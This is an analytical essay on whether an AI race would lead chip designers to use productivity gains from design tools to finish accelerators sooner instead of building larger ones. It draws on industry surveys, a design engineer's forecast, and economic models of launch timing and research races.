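# Would an AI race make chip designers use better tools for speed instead of bigger designs?

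## How a chip gets made, and three ways to spend a gain in design productivity

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a description of a chip into a layout that a factory can manufacture. This software has improved for decades, and AI systems have begun to do some of the engineers' work as well. Suppose a company's 150 engineers need two years to design an AI accelerator, a chip for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. If better tools tripled each engineer's output, the company could finish its next accelerator in eight months, or it could spend two years designing one three times as complex.

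Chip companies have mostly used gains in design productivity to make more complex chips. They might choose differently in a race to build more capable AI, when an early chip might be worth more than a better one. That depends partly on how much of a chip's schedule design takes up.

### The design stages

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip project into thirteen steps, from planning to volume production. Everything up to the handover to the factory is design work, which produces documents, code and files. The steps overlap, and work often returns to an earlier step, but the order is roughly as follows.

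The first stage is architecture. Managers set targets for power, performance and area (PPA, the usual measures of a chip design). Architects then decide which units the chip will have, how much memory sits near them and how much data the links between them must carry. The result is a block diagram with an area budget for each block. On an AI accelerator, a typical decision would be to double the width of the matrix-multiplication engines.

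Engineers then write the chip's logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between the chip's registers, its smallest memories, on each tick of the clock. In most large chips, only 20–30% of this code is custom, and the rest comes from blocks the company has reused or licensed, such as memory controllers.

Verification is the biggest job, and Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of total project effort. Engineers simulate the code, feed it millions of random but legal inputs and compare the outputs with those of a reference model. For some critical parts, they also prove mathematically that no input can cause a given fault. This produces evidence that the code is right and a long list of fixed bugs. Engineers get through most test cases quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks of specially written tests. Once the tests cover enough of the design and no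 serious bug remains open, the team freezes the code. Software engineers start on drivers and firmware before the freeze, using emulators, which are large machines that imitate the unfinished chip.

Physical design turns the code into geometry. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, using ready-made cells from the catalogue of the foundry (the company that will manufacture the chip). Other tools repeatedly place the cells and route the wires between them until every signal arrives in time. At a clock rate of 5 GHz, a signal has 0.2 nanoseconds to arrive, and the slowest path limits the clock rate for the rest of the chip. If a path stays too slow, engineers may have to revise the RTL. Final checks compare the layout with the foundry's manufacturing rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages. Engineers then send the finished design for manufacture as one very large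 file, a step called tape-out.

### The physical stages

Manufacturing begins when the foundry corrects the layout for the distortions of its optics and makes the masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip with light. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. In wafer fabrication, silicon discs go through thousands of processing steps over some months and come out covered with dies, the individual pieces of circuitry. No die can exceed the reticle limit of 26 by 33 millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Designers of AI accelerators want more silicon than that, so packaging, which joins several dies into one part that fits on a circuit board, has become a major stage of its own. AMD's MI455X accelerator, for example, has 12 logic dies and 320 billion transistors.

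Bring-up means getting the first manufactured chips to run and finding their faults. Sometimes the first version does not start at all. Engineers can work around some faults in firmware, but others need a re-spin, a corrected version of the chip that the foundry must manufacture. Each version is called a stepping. A small correction may change only some wiring layers. A large one goes back through design, verification and layout, and usually needs a complete new mask set. Bring-up therefore depends on both intellectual work and manufacturing. AI might well speed up the diagnosis of faults, but engineers can't start diagnosing until they have a chip to test.

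In qualification, engineers test whether the chips will last. They run them hot, typically for 72 to 168 hours, to weed out those that would fail early. The foundry then begins volume production, and other firms build the boards and servers around the chip.

ITRS's *Design* (2001), a chapter of the chip industry's joint technology roadmap, said that manufacturing cycles took weeks, with little uncertainty, while design and verification took months or years, with high uncertainty. For a leading-edge chip, the physical stages now take months too. Faster design work does not shorten the time from tape-out to deployment, so that time is the project's fixed latency.

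### Larger, sooner, or with fewer people

For the design stages a simple identity holds:

design time = design size / (productivity per engineer × number of engineers)

The bottom of the fraction, output per head times headcount, is design productivity, or how much verified design a team completes per month. *µComplexity*, by Bazeghi, Mesa-Martinez and colleagues, fits a formula of this kind to several processor designs. It estimates the person-months needed to write and verify the RTL as a weighted sum of measurements of the design, divided by a productivity factor for the team. Dividing the person-months by the number of engineers gives the time in months.

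With made-up units of design, the company from the opening example has these options once its tools improve:

| | Design size | Output per engineer per month | Engineers | Design time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tools | 3,600 | 1 | 150 | 24 months |
| Larger design | 10,800 | 3 | 150 | 24 months |
| Earlier finish | 3,600 | 3 | 150 | 8 months |
| Smaller team | 3,600 | 3 | 50 | 24 months |

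It can also combine them. For example, a 50% larger design would take all 150 engineers 12 months. Absorption means using the gain to make a larger or better design instead of finishing earlier.

Transistor count is a poor measure of "design size." Numetrics, a firm that benchmarks design teams, reported in its white paper *Measuring IC and ASIC Design Productivity* (2000) that transistor count accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in effort between projects, while the firm's own measure of complexity accounts for about half. Bazeghi and colleagues found that area and the number of standard cells predict effort poorly, while lines of RTL code predict it well, provided one counts a repeated component only once. AI accelerators repeat the same arithmetic units many times, so a company can add a lot of silicon by copying a block it has already verified, and the design size in the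 identity will grow much less than the chip.

The size category also includes refining a design, which makes the chip better even if its list of functions stays the same. For example, OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models cut the standard-cell area of two main units in its first accelerator, Jalapeño, by about 13% and 10%.

Raghunathan (2023), in *Design Complexity and Need for EDA*, reproduces an old planning table that gives numbers for the identity. The table comes from SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers. In the 1997 row, 210 staff spend three years on a chip of 13 million transistors. In the 2002 row, 800 staff spend three years on a chip of 130 million. Output per person rises 2.6-fold and the team grows 3.8-fold, which together allow a chip ten times the size. None of the productivity gain shortens the schedule. If the original 210 people had used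 the same gain to design another 13-million-transistor chip, they would have finished in just under 14 months. The table shows how the industry planned, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts transistors, the 2002 row appears to be a projection, and the three-year cycle was assumed.

The third use is a smaller team, which gets less attention in arguments about speed but is a large part of what tool vendors sell. ITRS estimated that a chip for a handheld device cost about $15 million to design in 2001 and would have cost $342 million without the advances in design technology since 1993. ITRS counted the whole gain as saved effort, though probably nobody would have attempted the chip at the higher price. In Bloomberg's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026), the EDA company Cadence presents its new AI assistant both as a way to design faster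 and as relief for a shortage of skilled engineers, but a company can't get the full benefit of both from the same gain.

Bazeghi, Mesa-Martínez and colleagues note in *Estimating Design Time for System Circuits*, a study of circuit boards, that adding workers shortens a job but lowers the productivity of each. A team of 50 might therefore do somewhat better than the table suggests. A larger complication for these estimates is that tools rarely speed up all the work at once. If verification takes 70% of the effort and a new tool triples productivity in everything else, total effort falls by only a fifth.

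Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, accept this point and argue that an AI agent must therefore handle the whole path from specification to layout. They work for Verkor, which develops such an agent, and they predict that teams will tape out the most complex designs in 3–6 months instead of 18–36. They also expect today's large teams to split into small ones, each with its own design, so they forecast both earlier finishes and smaller teams. In their demonstration, the agent took a small processor, roughly as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011, as far as a layout in 12 hours. That is impressive for an autonomous system, but the processor is far simpler than an accelerator with hundreds of billions of transistors.

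### What a race might change

An AI takeoff, or intelligence explosion, is a period in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive one:

- In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI systems.
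- In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work that makes each chip better, without any increase in the number of factories.
- In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories and more chips.

Chip design is part of the chip technology loop, which has a longer lag than the software loop but a shorter one than building factories.

Race pressure is the loss a developer expects from reaching a capability later than its rivals. Some developers evidently feel it already. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the AI race will go to the company that moves first to secure as much infrastructure as possible. Such a developer cares about time-to-capability, which is the time from the decision to build until enough hardware is in use to deliver the capability it wants. A few early chips in a laboratory are not enough. A shorter design phase does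 not reduce this time proportionally, because the physical stages still have to follow. If those stages took a year, cutting design from 24 months to 8 would cut the total from 36 months to 20.

One view is that larger designs will keep absorbing gains in productivity. Its supporters can point to the record, and to the complexity that companies already want but have not yet been able to build. According to Wong and colleagues, chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the effort per chip rises by a quarter every year if schedules stay the same, and a one-off tripling of productivity would offset only about five years of that growth. Tom's Hardware similarly argues that the trillion-transistor chips the industry hopes to build will have more blocks and interfaces, and so more cases to verify, and that companies will struggle to find the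 engineering hours unless their methods change. The cost of switching to a new chip also matters. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, doubts that his team will run very fast projects back to back, because a chip 2% better than the last one is not worth changing a fleet for. If each generation has to be a big improvement, even a developer in a hurry has a strong reason to choose a larger design.

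The rival view is that for decades companies used their gains for performance because that was what customers paid for. On this view, nothing in the identity requires that choice, and companies will take the gain as time if race pressure makes an earlier chip worth more. Forethought similarly argues that an actor trying to speed up AI progress would turn first to the improvements with the shortest lags, then try to shorten the lags themselves. Jalapeño is at least one case of a developer doing something like this. OpenAI gives nine months from initial design to tape-out, compared with the 18 months to two years that Ho calls the old baseline, and the team avoided difficult techniques such as 3D stacking. However, it was a new team's first chip, so there is no earlier OpenAI schedule to compare it with.

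Supporters of this second view sometimes cite the cost of being late. Wong and colleagues write that a three-month delay costs billions of dollars and that a chip a year late may fail altogether. Those losses give a company reason to meet its launch date, but not necessarily to beat it. If the date is firm and its tools improve, the company has good reason to keep the date and put more into the chip, which is absorption. Race pressure would lead to faster design only if it made a developer give up performance it could have had in order to launch before the planned date. OpenAI's belief about infrastructure doesn't show which kind of pressure it faces, since being "first" favors the earlier chip and having "as much as possible" may favor the better one.

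## Why past gains from design tools went into larger chips

In the 1990s the semiconductor industry worried that it would soon be able to manufacture larger chips than engineers had time to design. ITRS describes a design productivity gap, in which the number of available transistors grows faster than engineers' ability to design with them. The National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) put growth in chip complexity at roughly 60% a year and growth in design productivity at about 20%. At those rates, the work of designing a leading chip would increase almost 18-fold in ten years. Harry Foster's *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013) reports that SEMATECH warned in 1997 of rates of 40% and 20%, which would increase the work less than fivefold over the same period.

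All these rates are rough. Wong and colleagues also give 20% for productivity, in 2026. Productivity probably hasn't grown at the same rate for three decades, so some authors may be repeating an old estimate. In a set of slides called *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, Foster, a verification specialist at the EDA company Mentor Graphics (now part of Siemens), assumed that the number of transistors grows by 58% a year, the logic a team can design by 41%, and the logic it can verify by only 25%. If that is roughly right, faster tools for writing logic won't shorten a project much, because verification will hold it back.

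### What the surveys measured

The gap should have led to enormous teams or very long projects. Foster's 2013 talk began from the observation that the industry "never felt the effects". The best data on this come from a survey that Wilson Research Group runs for Mentor every two years. The 2020 edition had 1,492 participants from all the main chip-designing regions, and Mentor kept its own customer list out of the sample. Foster (2020), in *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, gives the average number of engineers on a chip project at its busiest point:

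| Year | Design engineers | Verification engineers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| 2010 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 15.7 |
| 2012 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| 2014 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 21.1 |
| 2016 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 22.1 |
| 2018 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 21.5 |
| 2020 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 21.7 |

At SEMATECH's rates, the work per chip would have grown more than sevenfold over these 13 years. The average team grew by about 70%, and most of the new people were verification engineers.

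Reuse explains much of the difference. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity*, an article on the 2020 survey, Joe Mallett of the EDA company Synopsys says that a chip might have had 20 blocks a decade earlier, half of them reused, and now has 60, with 70% reused. So the number of blocks tripled, but the number of new ones rose only from 10 to 18. Companies also began to buy ready-made test code. Siemens (2013) reports that engineers were writing 24% less new verification code than three years before, while their use of outside verification packages had more than doubled. Reuse still takes work, as the title of Design & Reuse's *Effort behind reusing IP blocks is underestimated* (2007) suggests, but much less than designing everything again.

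Mallett's numbers are also a good example of absorption. Designers used the higher rate of reuse to build the 60-block chip. If they had applied it to the old 20-block chip, they would have had to create only six new blocks instead of ten, and could have finished earlier.

Some of the growth also went into new kinds of requirements. The share of projects with at least one processor embedded in the chip rose from 52% in 2004 to 68% in 2020, according to Siemens' *Part 7* (2020). In 2020, 54% of projects had security features to verify, and 36% had more than 80 million logic gates.

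### Did projects get shorter?

Semiconductor Engineering says that designs have become larger and yet "design time has shortened", while team sizes have stayed essentially flat. If so, companies have already used part of the gains from better tools to finish designs sooner, rather than putting all of them into larger chips.

The evidence in the article is thin, though. Its two charts show team size and whether projects finished on schedule, but not how long projects took. A project planned for 12 months that takes 13 counts as late, as does one planned for 24 that takes 26. The article also concludes that productivity has roughly matched complexity since 2016. If team sizes stayed the same, projects would take as long as before.

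Average team size may have stayed flat partly because the mix of surveyed projects changed. In 2020, projects with fewer than a million gates averaged about 10 engineers, and those with more than 80 million averaged about 34. Siemens notes that the survey included more and more of the small projects, many of them sensor chips for cars and connected devices. If a tenth of all projects moved from the largest class to the smallest, the average team would shrink by more than two engineers even if no company changed how it worked. Jeremiah Cessna of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that headcounts are probably steady for single blocks but rising for leading-edge chips. AI accelerators are leading-edge chips, so the survey average is a poor guide to how their team sizes are changing.

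Ron Collett, who ran the benchmarking firm Numetrics, had interpreted the data the opposite way ten years earlier. In *The rise and fall of productivity*, Collett (2010) argues that productivity was rising in absolute terms but falling relative to complexity. His evidence is that companies kept adding engineers, whereas team sizes would have stayed flat if productivity had kept pace. This inference holds only if schedules stayed the same length, which he assumes.

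There is good evidence that designs grew and that teams did not shrink, but much weaker evidence about whether design time fell. This gap is odd because IEEE's *Design Productivity* calls cycle time, from specification to tape-out or release, the measure most directly tied to competition over launch dates. Later surveys don't help much with the long trend, because Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that its method of recruiting participants changed between 2022 and 2024. Large schedule reductions would probably have been noticed, but the surveys can't rule out that companies used a modest part of their gains to finish chips sooner.

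### More transistors to fill

One explanation for why these gains went into larger chips is that factories kept supplying more transistors. With each new manufacturing process, or node, designers could fit more logic into the same area. Mallett describes designers adding functions because they fit into the next generation at about the same cost. Chipmakers also had factories to pay for. ITRS calls "fill the fab" the rallying cry of design technology, because investment in new factories was at risk unless there were chips to make in them.

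New nodes also used up some of the productivity gain, because engineers needed it just to keep the same design from taking longer. Cessna recalls that when the industry changed the shape of its transistors around 2012, the layout rules became so awkward that companies were looking for every layout contractor they could find. Better methods later removed most of the extra work.

If chips grew mainly because more transistors became available, companies in a race will keep building bigger chips for as long as new nodes and better packaging give them room. But bigger chips need not mean longer projects, since accelerator designers can fill much of the extra silicon with copies of verified blocks. This explanation is therefore a stronger reason to expect larger chips than to expect longer projects.

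Projects on older nodes, where the number of transistors per square millimetre has stopped rising, could help test the supply explanation. If it is right, better tools should have shortened those projects. Cessna says that engineers carry new methods back to older nodes and get "better performance, better speed, better efficiency" from them. These are mostly improvements to the chip, and none is clearly about finishing earlier. That counts somewhat against the supply explanation, although it is one remark by a manager at a tool vendor.

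### Dates that were already fixed

Finishing early may also have been worth little. A phone maker that launches every autumn doesn't need its processor in the spring, and a chip designed for a new node has to wait until the foundry is ready to make it. Wong and colleagues write that managers also set strict deadlines so that engineers can move to the next project, and that they arrange wafers, memory and packaging well in advance. A team that gets ahead of a schedule like this will probably use the spare weeks to improve the chip.

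Stephane Leclerc, a design engineering director at Cadence, told Semiconductor Engineering that a stricter design method raised his group's productivity by 30–40% and increased area by less than 1%. The layout was ready sooner, so the designers had time to adjust it and improve performance. The group seems to have done this because it had time left, not because it had decided in advance to build a more ambitious chip.

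If fixed release dates were the main reason past gains went into larger chips, rivals who start competing on date will use more of their gains to finish sooner, because an early chip is now worth something. They can do this only if they control the date. If a company has to wait for a new manufacturing process or for the memory it has booked, a design finished early will have to wait too, and the company might as well have kept improving it.

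One could test this explanation by looking at projects where a tool saves the team several months partway through. If launch dates are the reason gains go into larger chips, a team with a yearly launch will keep its tape-out date, while a team using a mature node, with no launch season and spare factory capacity, will move its date forward. If both teams keep their dates, something other than the calendar is causing the gains to go into larger chips.

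Frequent launches are not good evidence of fast design, because a company can work on several chips at once. DeepChip's *ESNUG 520 Item 1* (2013) presents Apple's five processors in 31 months as an example of hardware designers working in releases, as software developers do, and argues that teams must master reuse to win the race to market. Apple launched a chip every six to eight months, but each one might still have taken years to design.

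### Buyers who wanted performance

Companies may also have built better chips because customers paid for them. According to Wong and colleagues, planners usually study what competitors have on the market, then express a new chip's performance and power targets as percentage improvements over the previous generation. A company that uses better tools to release a chip six months early, but with last year's performance, will lose sales if its customers would rather wait for a stronger chip.

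A race would lead chip designers to use better tools for speed instead of larger chips only to the extent that buyers would accept lower performance to get chips sooner. An AI developer that expects to lose a great deal by waiting may pay for a weaker chip now. Another may care most about how much computing it can get from a limited supply of power or factory capacity, and it will want the better chip.

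Projects in trouble are the best place to look for this cause. When a team can't finish the full design by the planned date, a company that cares most about the date will drop features, while one whose customers care most about performance will delay the chip. About two-thirds of the chip projects in Foster's survey finished late in 2012, 2016 and 2020, but this is weak evidence that companies protect the design, because some delays may come from serious bugs that the team has to fix in any case. Better evidence would be how often companies removed working features to save time, and whether customers paid extra to get a weaker chip early.

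These causes can all affect the same project. A new node supplies the transistors, sets the earliest date the chip can be made, and provides part of the performance buyers are waiting for. This is probably why nobody had to separate the causes while companies competed in the usual way.

### A forecast from a design engineer

In 2021, Google researchers reported that machine learning could do floorplanning, the job of deciding where each block goes on a chip. Google had used the results in its next generation of AI processors. In an online discussion that followed, one participant guessed that such methods would improve training performance per dollar by around 10%, with smaller gains later. The participant thought the methods might save a lot of design time, but suspected that production was the main bottleneck.

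An engineer who had worked in physical design and processor verification replied that the direct gain in chip performance would probably be under 1%, and saw more value in faster feedback. Placement and routing tools often run for a week, and the teams around them can include hundreds of people. But the engineer predicted that if physical design took no time, the freed resources would go into new RTL design rather than verification, and the total time and money spent on a chip would stay the same.

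The main reason the engineer gave was inertia, since chip companies and their customers are used to a cycle of one to two years. If a tool cut verification from 12 months to 11, the engineer would spend the extra month revising the RTL or running more simulations. A cut from 12 months to six could in theory double income. Even then, the engineer thought a new iPhone every six months would seem strange, and doubted that companies would release AI chips more than once a year. The engineer also mentioned business models, the complexity of designs and the overlap of skills between teams, but did not elaborate.

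The first participant objected that even a design only 1% better could matter a great deal if it arrived much sooner. Another person, who had worked on hardware verification tools, said the important change would be that researchers could get custom hardware for a new type of AI model faster, perhaps within days instead of years, and thought custom designs could run new tasks 10 to 1,000 times faster. A critic answered that earlier speedups of this kind came from devoting more of a chip's transistors to useful arithmetic, and that less than a factor of ten remained. The engineer partly agreed that speed could be valuable, but repeated that verification was the bottleneck and said tools would definitely not automate it within ten years.

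The engineer's account of absorption is plausible, but the claim about verification is its weakest part. Running more simulations, the engineer's own example, is verification, so some of the spare time does go there. New RTL also has to pass verification before tape-out, so if a company moved everyone to writing logic, unchecked code would pile up and the schedule would get longer. According to Foster's figures, companies responded to larger designs by more than doubling their verification engineers between 2007 and 2020, while design engineers increased by about a third. The ten years covered by the forecast are not over, but Siemens reports in 2026 that AI is beginning to change how engineers generate tests, analyze coverage and find bugs.

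### Will the causes persist?

Past productivity gains went into larger chips, but we can expect the next one to do the same only if whatever caused this is still there. A race would affect the possible causes very differently. It would not stop new nodes from supplying transistors, but it could quickly change what buyers want and which launch dates make sense.

The size of the gain matters too. Most of the record comes from a period when productivity rose by perhaps 20% a year. On a 24-month project, a 20% gain saves four months, which a team can easily use up on refinements. Tripling productivity saves 16 months. The engineer in the 2021 discussion, who expected teams to keep to their habits, still hesitated when the saving was half a year. Teams that kept their habits through many small gains might change them after a large one, especially if a rival does so first.

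People who expect gains from design tools to keep going into larger chips can fairly reply that pressure to deliver chips quickly is not new. In 2001 the ITRS already called time-to-market a critical issue for chip customers, and designs kept growing for the next two decades. If ordinary competition over delivery dates were enough to end this pattern, it should have done so by now. To end it, an AI race would have to make early chips much more valuable than they were to phone makers, or make extra performance less valuable.

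AI developers that design accelerators for their own data centers could most easily switch to using better tools to finish chips sooner instead of making them larger. They are their own customers and have no autumn launch to wait for. Their preference for performance and much of their launch calendar are internal policies that managers could change quickly. They would still have to wait for the foundry and for memory, so the old pattern may last longest in the parts of the schedule that other companies control.

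## When better tools shorten a schedule: the models

Economists and management researchers have built several models of the choice between releasing a product earlier and making it better. Whether better tools shorten or lengthen a project depends largely on each model's definition of success.

### A fixed sales window

In *New Product Development*, Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996) built what they believed was the first mathematical model of the trade-off between a product's performance and its launch date. They cite a McKinsey study in which companies lost 33% of after-tax profit when they shipped a product six months late, but only 3.5% when they overspent on development by half. They also mention that General Electric launched a refrigerator with a new type of compressor too early, and had to recall and fix more than a million of them.

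In the model, a company sells an old product while it develops a replacement. Development has a design stage, then a process stage in which engineers test prototypes and work out how to manufacture the product. Each stage adds performance at a steady speed, which depends on the team's size and productivity. The new product then replaces the old one and earns money until the sales window closes, after which it is worth nothing. The model is meant for products that quickly go out of date, such as software, computer hardware and consumer electronics.

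A product's market share is its performance divided by the sum of its own performance and the rival's. A product with a performance of 3 would take 75% of the market from a rival with a performance of 1. The rival's performance never changes. The company picks the launch date that maximizes its total profit over the window:

total profit = (old product's profit per month × months before launch) + (new product's profit per month × months left in the window) − (wages per month × months of development)

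Another month of development gives the new product a larger market share, but leaves it one month less to sell.

One result is that the company should spend as much of its time as possible in whichever stage adds performance faster. This assumes that the stages' contributions add up, which fits chips poorly because new RTL is useless until somebody has verified it.

The result that matters more for chip design is that when development gets faster, the company should always launch a better product, but not always launch it earlier. If a team improves its product so slowly that the project is barely profitable, the company does best to stop early and sell what it has. When the team speeds up a little, each month of work improves the product more, so a longer project becomes worthwhile. At higher speeds, the product already has a large market share and more performance wins few extra customers,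 so any further increase in speed brings the launch forward. Faster development therefore delays the launch only when the team's speed lies between two bounds.

How wide is that range? If there is no old product and wages are negligible, the best launch date simplifies to

launch date = T / (1 + √(1 + sT/c))

where T is the length of the window, s is the performance the team adds per unit of time, and c is the rival's performance. Cohen and colleagues give an example with T = 10, s = 0.2 and c = 1, in which the company should launch at 3.7. If s triples to 0.6, the formula gives 2.7, and performance at launch more than doubles. So in the authors' own example, a large gain in productivity makes the product both earlier and better.

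With the small wage cost in the example, faster development delays the launch only at speeds between about 0.001 and 0.022. The team in the example is already nine times faster than the upper bound. The range widens as development gets more expensive. If wages were half the profit that the whole market could yield in the same time, the range would be 0.05 to about 0.27, and a small gain in speed would delay this team's launch. The model therefore supports absorption less strongly than its headline result suggests. It shows that companies may rationally take a gain as performance alone, but mainly when development is slow or costly compared with what the product earns.

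### What a race would change in the model

In an AI race, competing chip designers would probably get similar tools at around the same time, so the assumption that the rival's performance stays fixed is the first to fail. Suppose the rival's performance triples along with the company's speed. Then sT/c is the same as before, and the best launch date goes back to 3.7. The chip's performance triples and the schedule does not change, which is complete absorption. This compares two fixed levels of rival performance, so it does not fully describe how two companies would respond to each other. But it shows that competition can lead a company to use better tools to improve its chip, because using them only to finish sooner would leave it with a much weaker chip than its rival's.

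Cohen and colleagues also simulated a rival whose product appears partway through the window. If the rival arrived before the company's planned launch, the company kept its plan. If the rival arrived later, the company usually postponed its launch and built a better product. Only a very late rival made it launch sooner. These results don't support the common idea that an expected competitor makes companies hurry, but the model assumes that the rival's launch date doesn't depend on what the company does and that being first earns no special reward.

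A shorter window does bring the launch forward. Cutting it from 10 to 5 moved the best launch date from 3.7 to 2.1, a reduction of 43%. In the model, the company knows when the window will close. In a race, it might close when a rival reaches some capability, on a date nobody knows in advance. If the chance of its closing is the same every month, the expected value of a future launch falls at a constant rate, as it would with a discount rate. The model has no discounting, so profit in the last month of the window counts as much as profit in the first.

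The model also has no fixed latency, so its product goes on sale as soon as development ends. A chip's fixed latency uses up part of the window. With a window of 10 and a fixed latency of 5, the best development time in the example would be 2.1, and the chip would launch at 7.1.

A company also loses less by waiting if its old product is good. Cohen and colleagues find that a company replacing its own product should always launch later than one with nothing to replace, and should wait longer the better its old product is. By this reasoning, a developer with a good accelerator already in its data centers has less reason to hurry than a newcomer, unless the newcomer can buy good chips from another company.

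Team size is fixed in the 1996 model, so the company can't launch earlier by hiring more people. *An Analysis of Several New Product Performance Metrics* (Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho, 2000) lets the company choose how much labor and money to put in, and studies what happens when managers give a team a single target. An overly ambitious launch date makes the team use more resources and deliver a weaker product. An overly ambitious performance target also makes the team use more resources, and the product can miss its market window. A developer that responds to a race by setting an early launch date could therefore get an expensive chip with modest performance. That would be a good decision only if launching early were worth the added expense and lost performance.

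### Catching a rival or getting there first

A company that is behind faces a different decision from one that might still be first. Bayus (1997), in *Speed-to-Market and New Product Performance Trade-offs*, models the two situations separately and looks for the best launch date and product performance in each.

In one situation, a competitor has just launched, and the company has to decide whether to speed up to catch it. A quick, low-performance product is the best choice when the sales window is relatively short, development is expensive, and the competitor is weak enough that the company doesn't need a very good product to compete. If sales are high and development costs are relatively flat, the company should choose a quick, high-performance product.

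In the other situation, the company could beat its competitor to market. Doing this with a high-performance product is best when the window is long, sales are high and development costs are relatively flat, because the company then earns enough to cover the extra cost of hurrying. Bayus finds that beating a competitor with a low-performance product is not the best choice in any of the cases he considers.

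This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that developers in an AI race would rush out modest chips just to be first. It is weaker evidence if being first is valuable in itself. The company in Bayus's model wants profit over a product's life, and the leading product has to keep selling. A developer that needs a chip to train one decisive AI model might not mind if a much better chip appeared a few months later.

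Better tools and faster progress could also have opposite effects in this model. Tools that reduce the extra cost of working quickly and well would favor chips that are both early and strong. A takeoff in which chips go out of date within months would shorten the window, giving a company behind a weak rival more reason to build a quick, modest chip.

Studies of real companies give some support to the view that speed helps a company only under certain conditions. Datar, Jordan and colleagues (1997), in *Advantages of Time-Based New Product Development in a Fast-Cycle Industry*, studied three suppliers of computer components and found that a lead over competitors increased market share. A lead in generating the concept or reaching volume production helped more than a lead in developing the prototype. They also found thresholds for both leads and lags, so a small head start may have little effect.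 Ittner and Larcker (1997), in *Product Development Cycle Time and Organizational Performance*, studied 184 organizations in the computer and car industries and found that a faster development cycle did not by itself guarantee better financial or overall results. The first sample is very small, and neither study covers a market where coming second could be disastrous.

### Races to a fixed target

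Economists who study research races usually simplify the problem differently, by fixing what the companies are trying to invent and asking how much each will spend to get it sooner. The standard example is a race for a patent, which goes only to the first inventor.

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical companies each pay a sum at the start, and a larger sum buys a higher chance of success in each month. As more companies join, each one spends less, because it is less likely to win and pays whether or not it does. The first success still comes earlier on average, because more companies are trying. With made-up numbers, two companies that each have a 5% chance of success per month will wait about 10 months on average for the first success, while four companies with a 4% chance each will wait a little over six. Loury also finds that each company spends more than would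 be best for society, because much of the work is duplicated.

Lee and Wilde's response with the same main title, *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), changed one assumption and reversed the result about spending. In their model, companies pay month by month and stop as soon as one of them wins. More rivals still reduce each company's chance of winning, but they also reduce the number of months it expects to pay. On balance, each company spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals.

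Chip projects have both types of cost. Engineers' salaries stop if a company cancels the project, but the money spent on a mask set is gone. A company might still finish its chip after a competitor launches one, since the second chip is still useful. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) allows for this by rewarding companies that imitate the winner. Companies in the model can also change their effort as the race goes on. More rivals make every company work harder if the winner takes everything, but if imitators get a share, more rivals can increase or reduce effort, depending on how the rewards change with the number of companies. In one example, where imitators do as well as the winner, more rivals make every company work less.

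In Reinganum's model, companies work faster when the winner's reward rises and more slowly when the imitator's reward rises. The gap between those two rewards is close to what race pressure means for a chip designer.

Her model also includes something like better tools, in the case where the invention requires less knowledge on average. Companies respond by working harder if winning is worth enough more than imitating. With two companies, a premium of about 36% for the winner is enough. They then reach the target sooner, both because the task is easier and because they put more effort into it. If imitators do just as well as the winner, companies put less effort into an easier project for most of the race, which resembles the third use of a productivity gain, a smaller team.

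Better tools should therefore shorten the race if the target is fixed and first place is worth much more than second. These models can't show whether companies would prefer a larger design, because they don't include that option. They are most useful for studying a race to a known threshold, and of little use when each developer keeps raising its own target.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* questions whether the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum describe races at all, because in them a company's past research has no effect on its current chance of success, so no company can pull ahead. Chip projects are different, since a team that has finished verification is ahead of one that is still writing RTL. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) model a race between two companies that must each complete two stages. The leader works harder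 than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. If this carries over to chips, the pressure to finish quickly would be strongest between developers that are nearly level.

### One chip under four definitions of success

The effect of better tools on a schedule depends heavily on what the company wants, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Reused blocks give the company's new chip a performance of 6 before any design work. Each month of design adds k, so after t months the chip has a performance of 6 + kt. Manufacturing and testing then take another L months and add no performance. At first k = 1, and new tools triple it to 3.

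Suppose the chip will be useless W months after the project starts, and that its value is its performance multiplied by the months of use. The company maximizes

(6 + kt)(W − L − t)

which gives a design time of t = (W − L)/2 − 6/(2k). If W − L is 24 months, the old tools lead to 9 months of design and a performance of 15. The new tools lead to 11 months and a performance of 39. Design productivity has tripled and the chip is two months later.

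Faster tools lengthen the best schedule from nine months to 11 because the chip reuses existing blocks. Without reused blocks, the best design time would be 12 months whatever the tools. With slow tools, these blocks provide a large part of the chip's performance, and the company wants to start using them before they go out of date. With faster tools, the reused part matters less, so the company loses less by continuing to design. The extra two months add little value, since the 11-month design is worth 507 and a nine-month design would be worth 495. For a fixed window, taking the whole gain as time would be a large mistake, because stopping at the old performance of 15 after three months would give only 315.

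In Cohen and colleagues' example, by contrast, tripling the team's speed brought the launch forward. Their example ties a product's value to its market share, which can't exceed 100%, so extra performance becomes less and less valuable, whereas in this model doubling performance always doubles the value. Which assumption better fits an AI developer depends on whether it can keep making good use of more computing.

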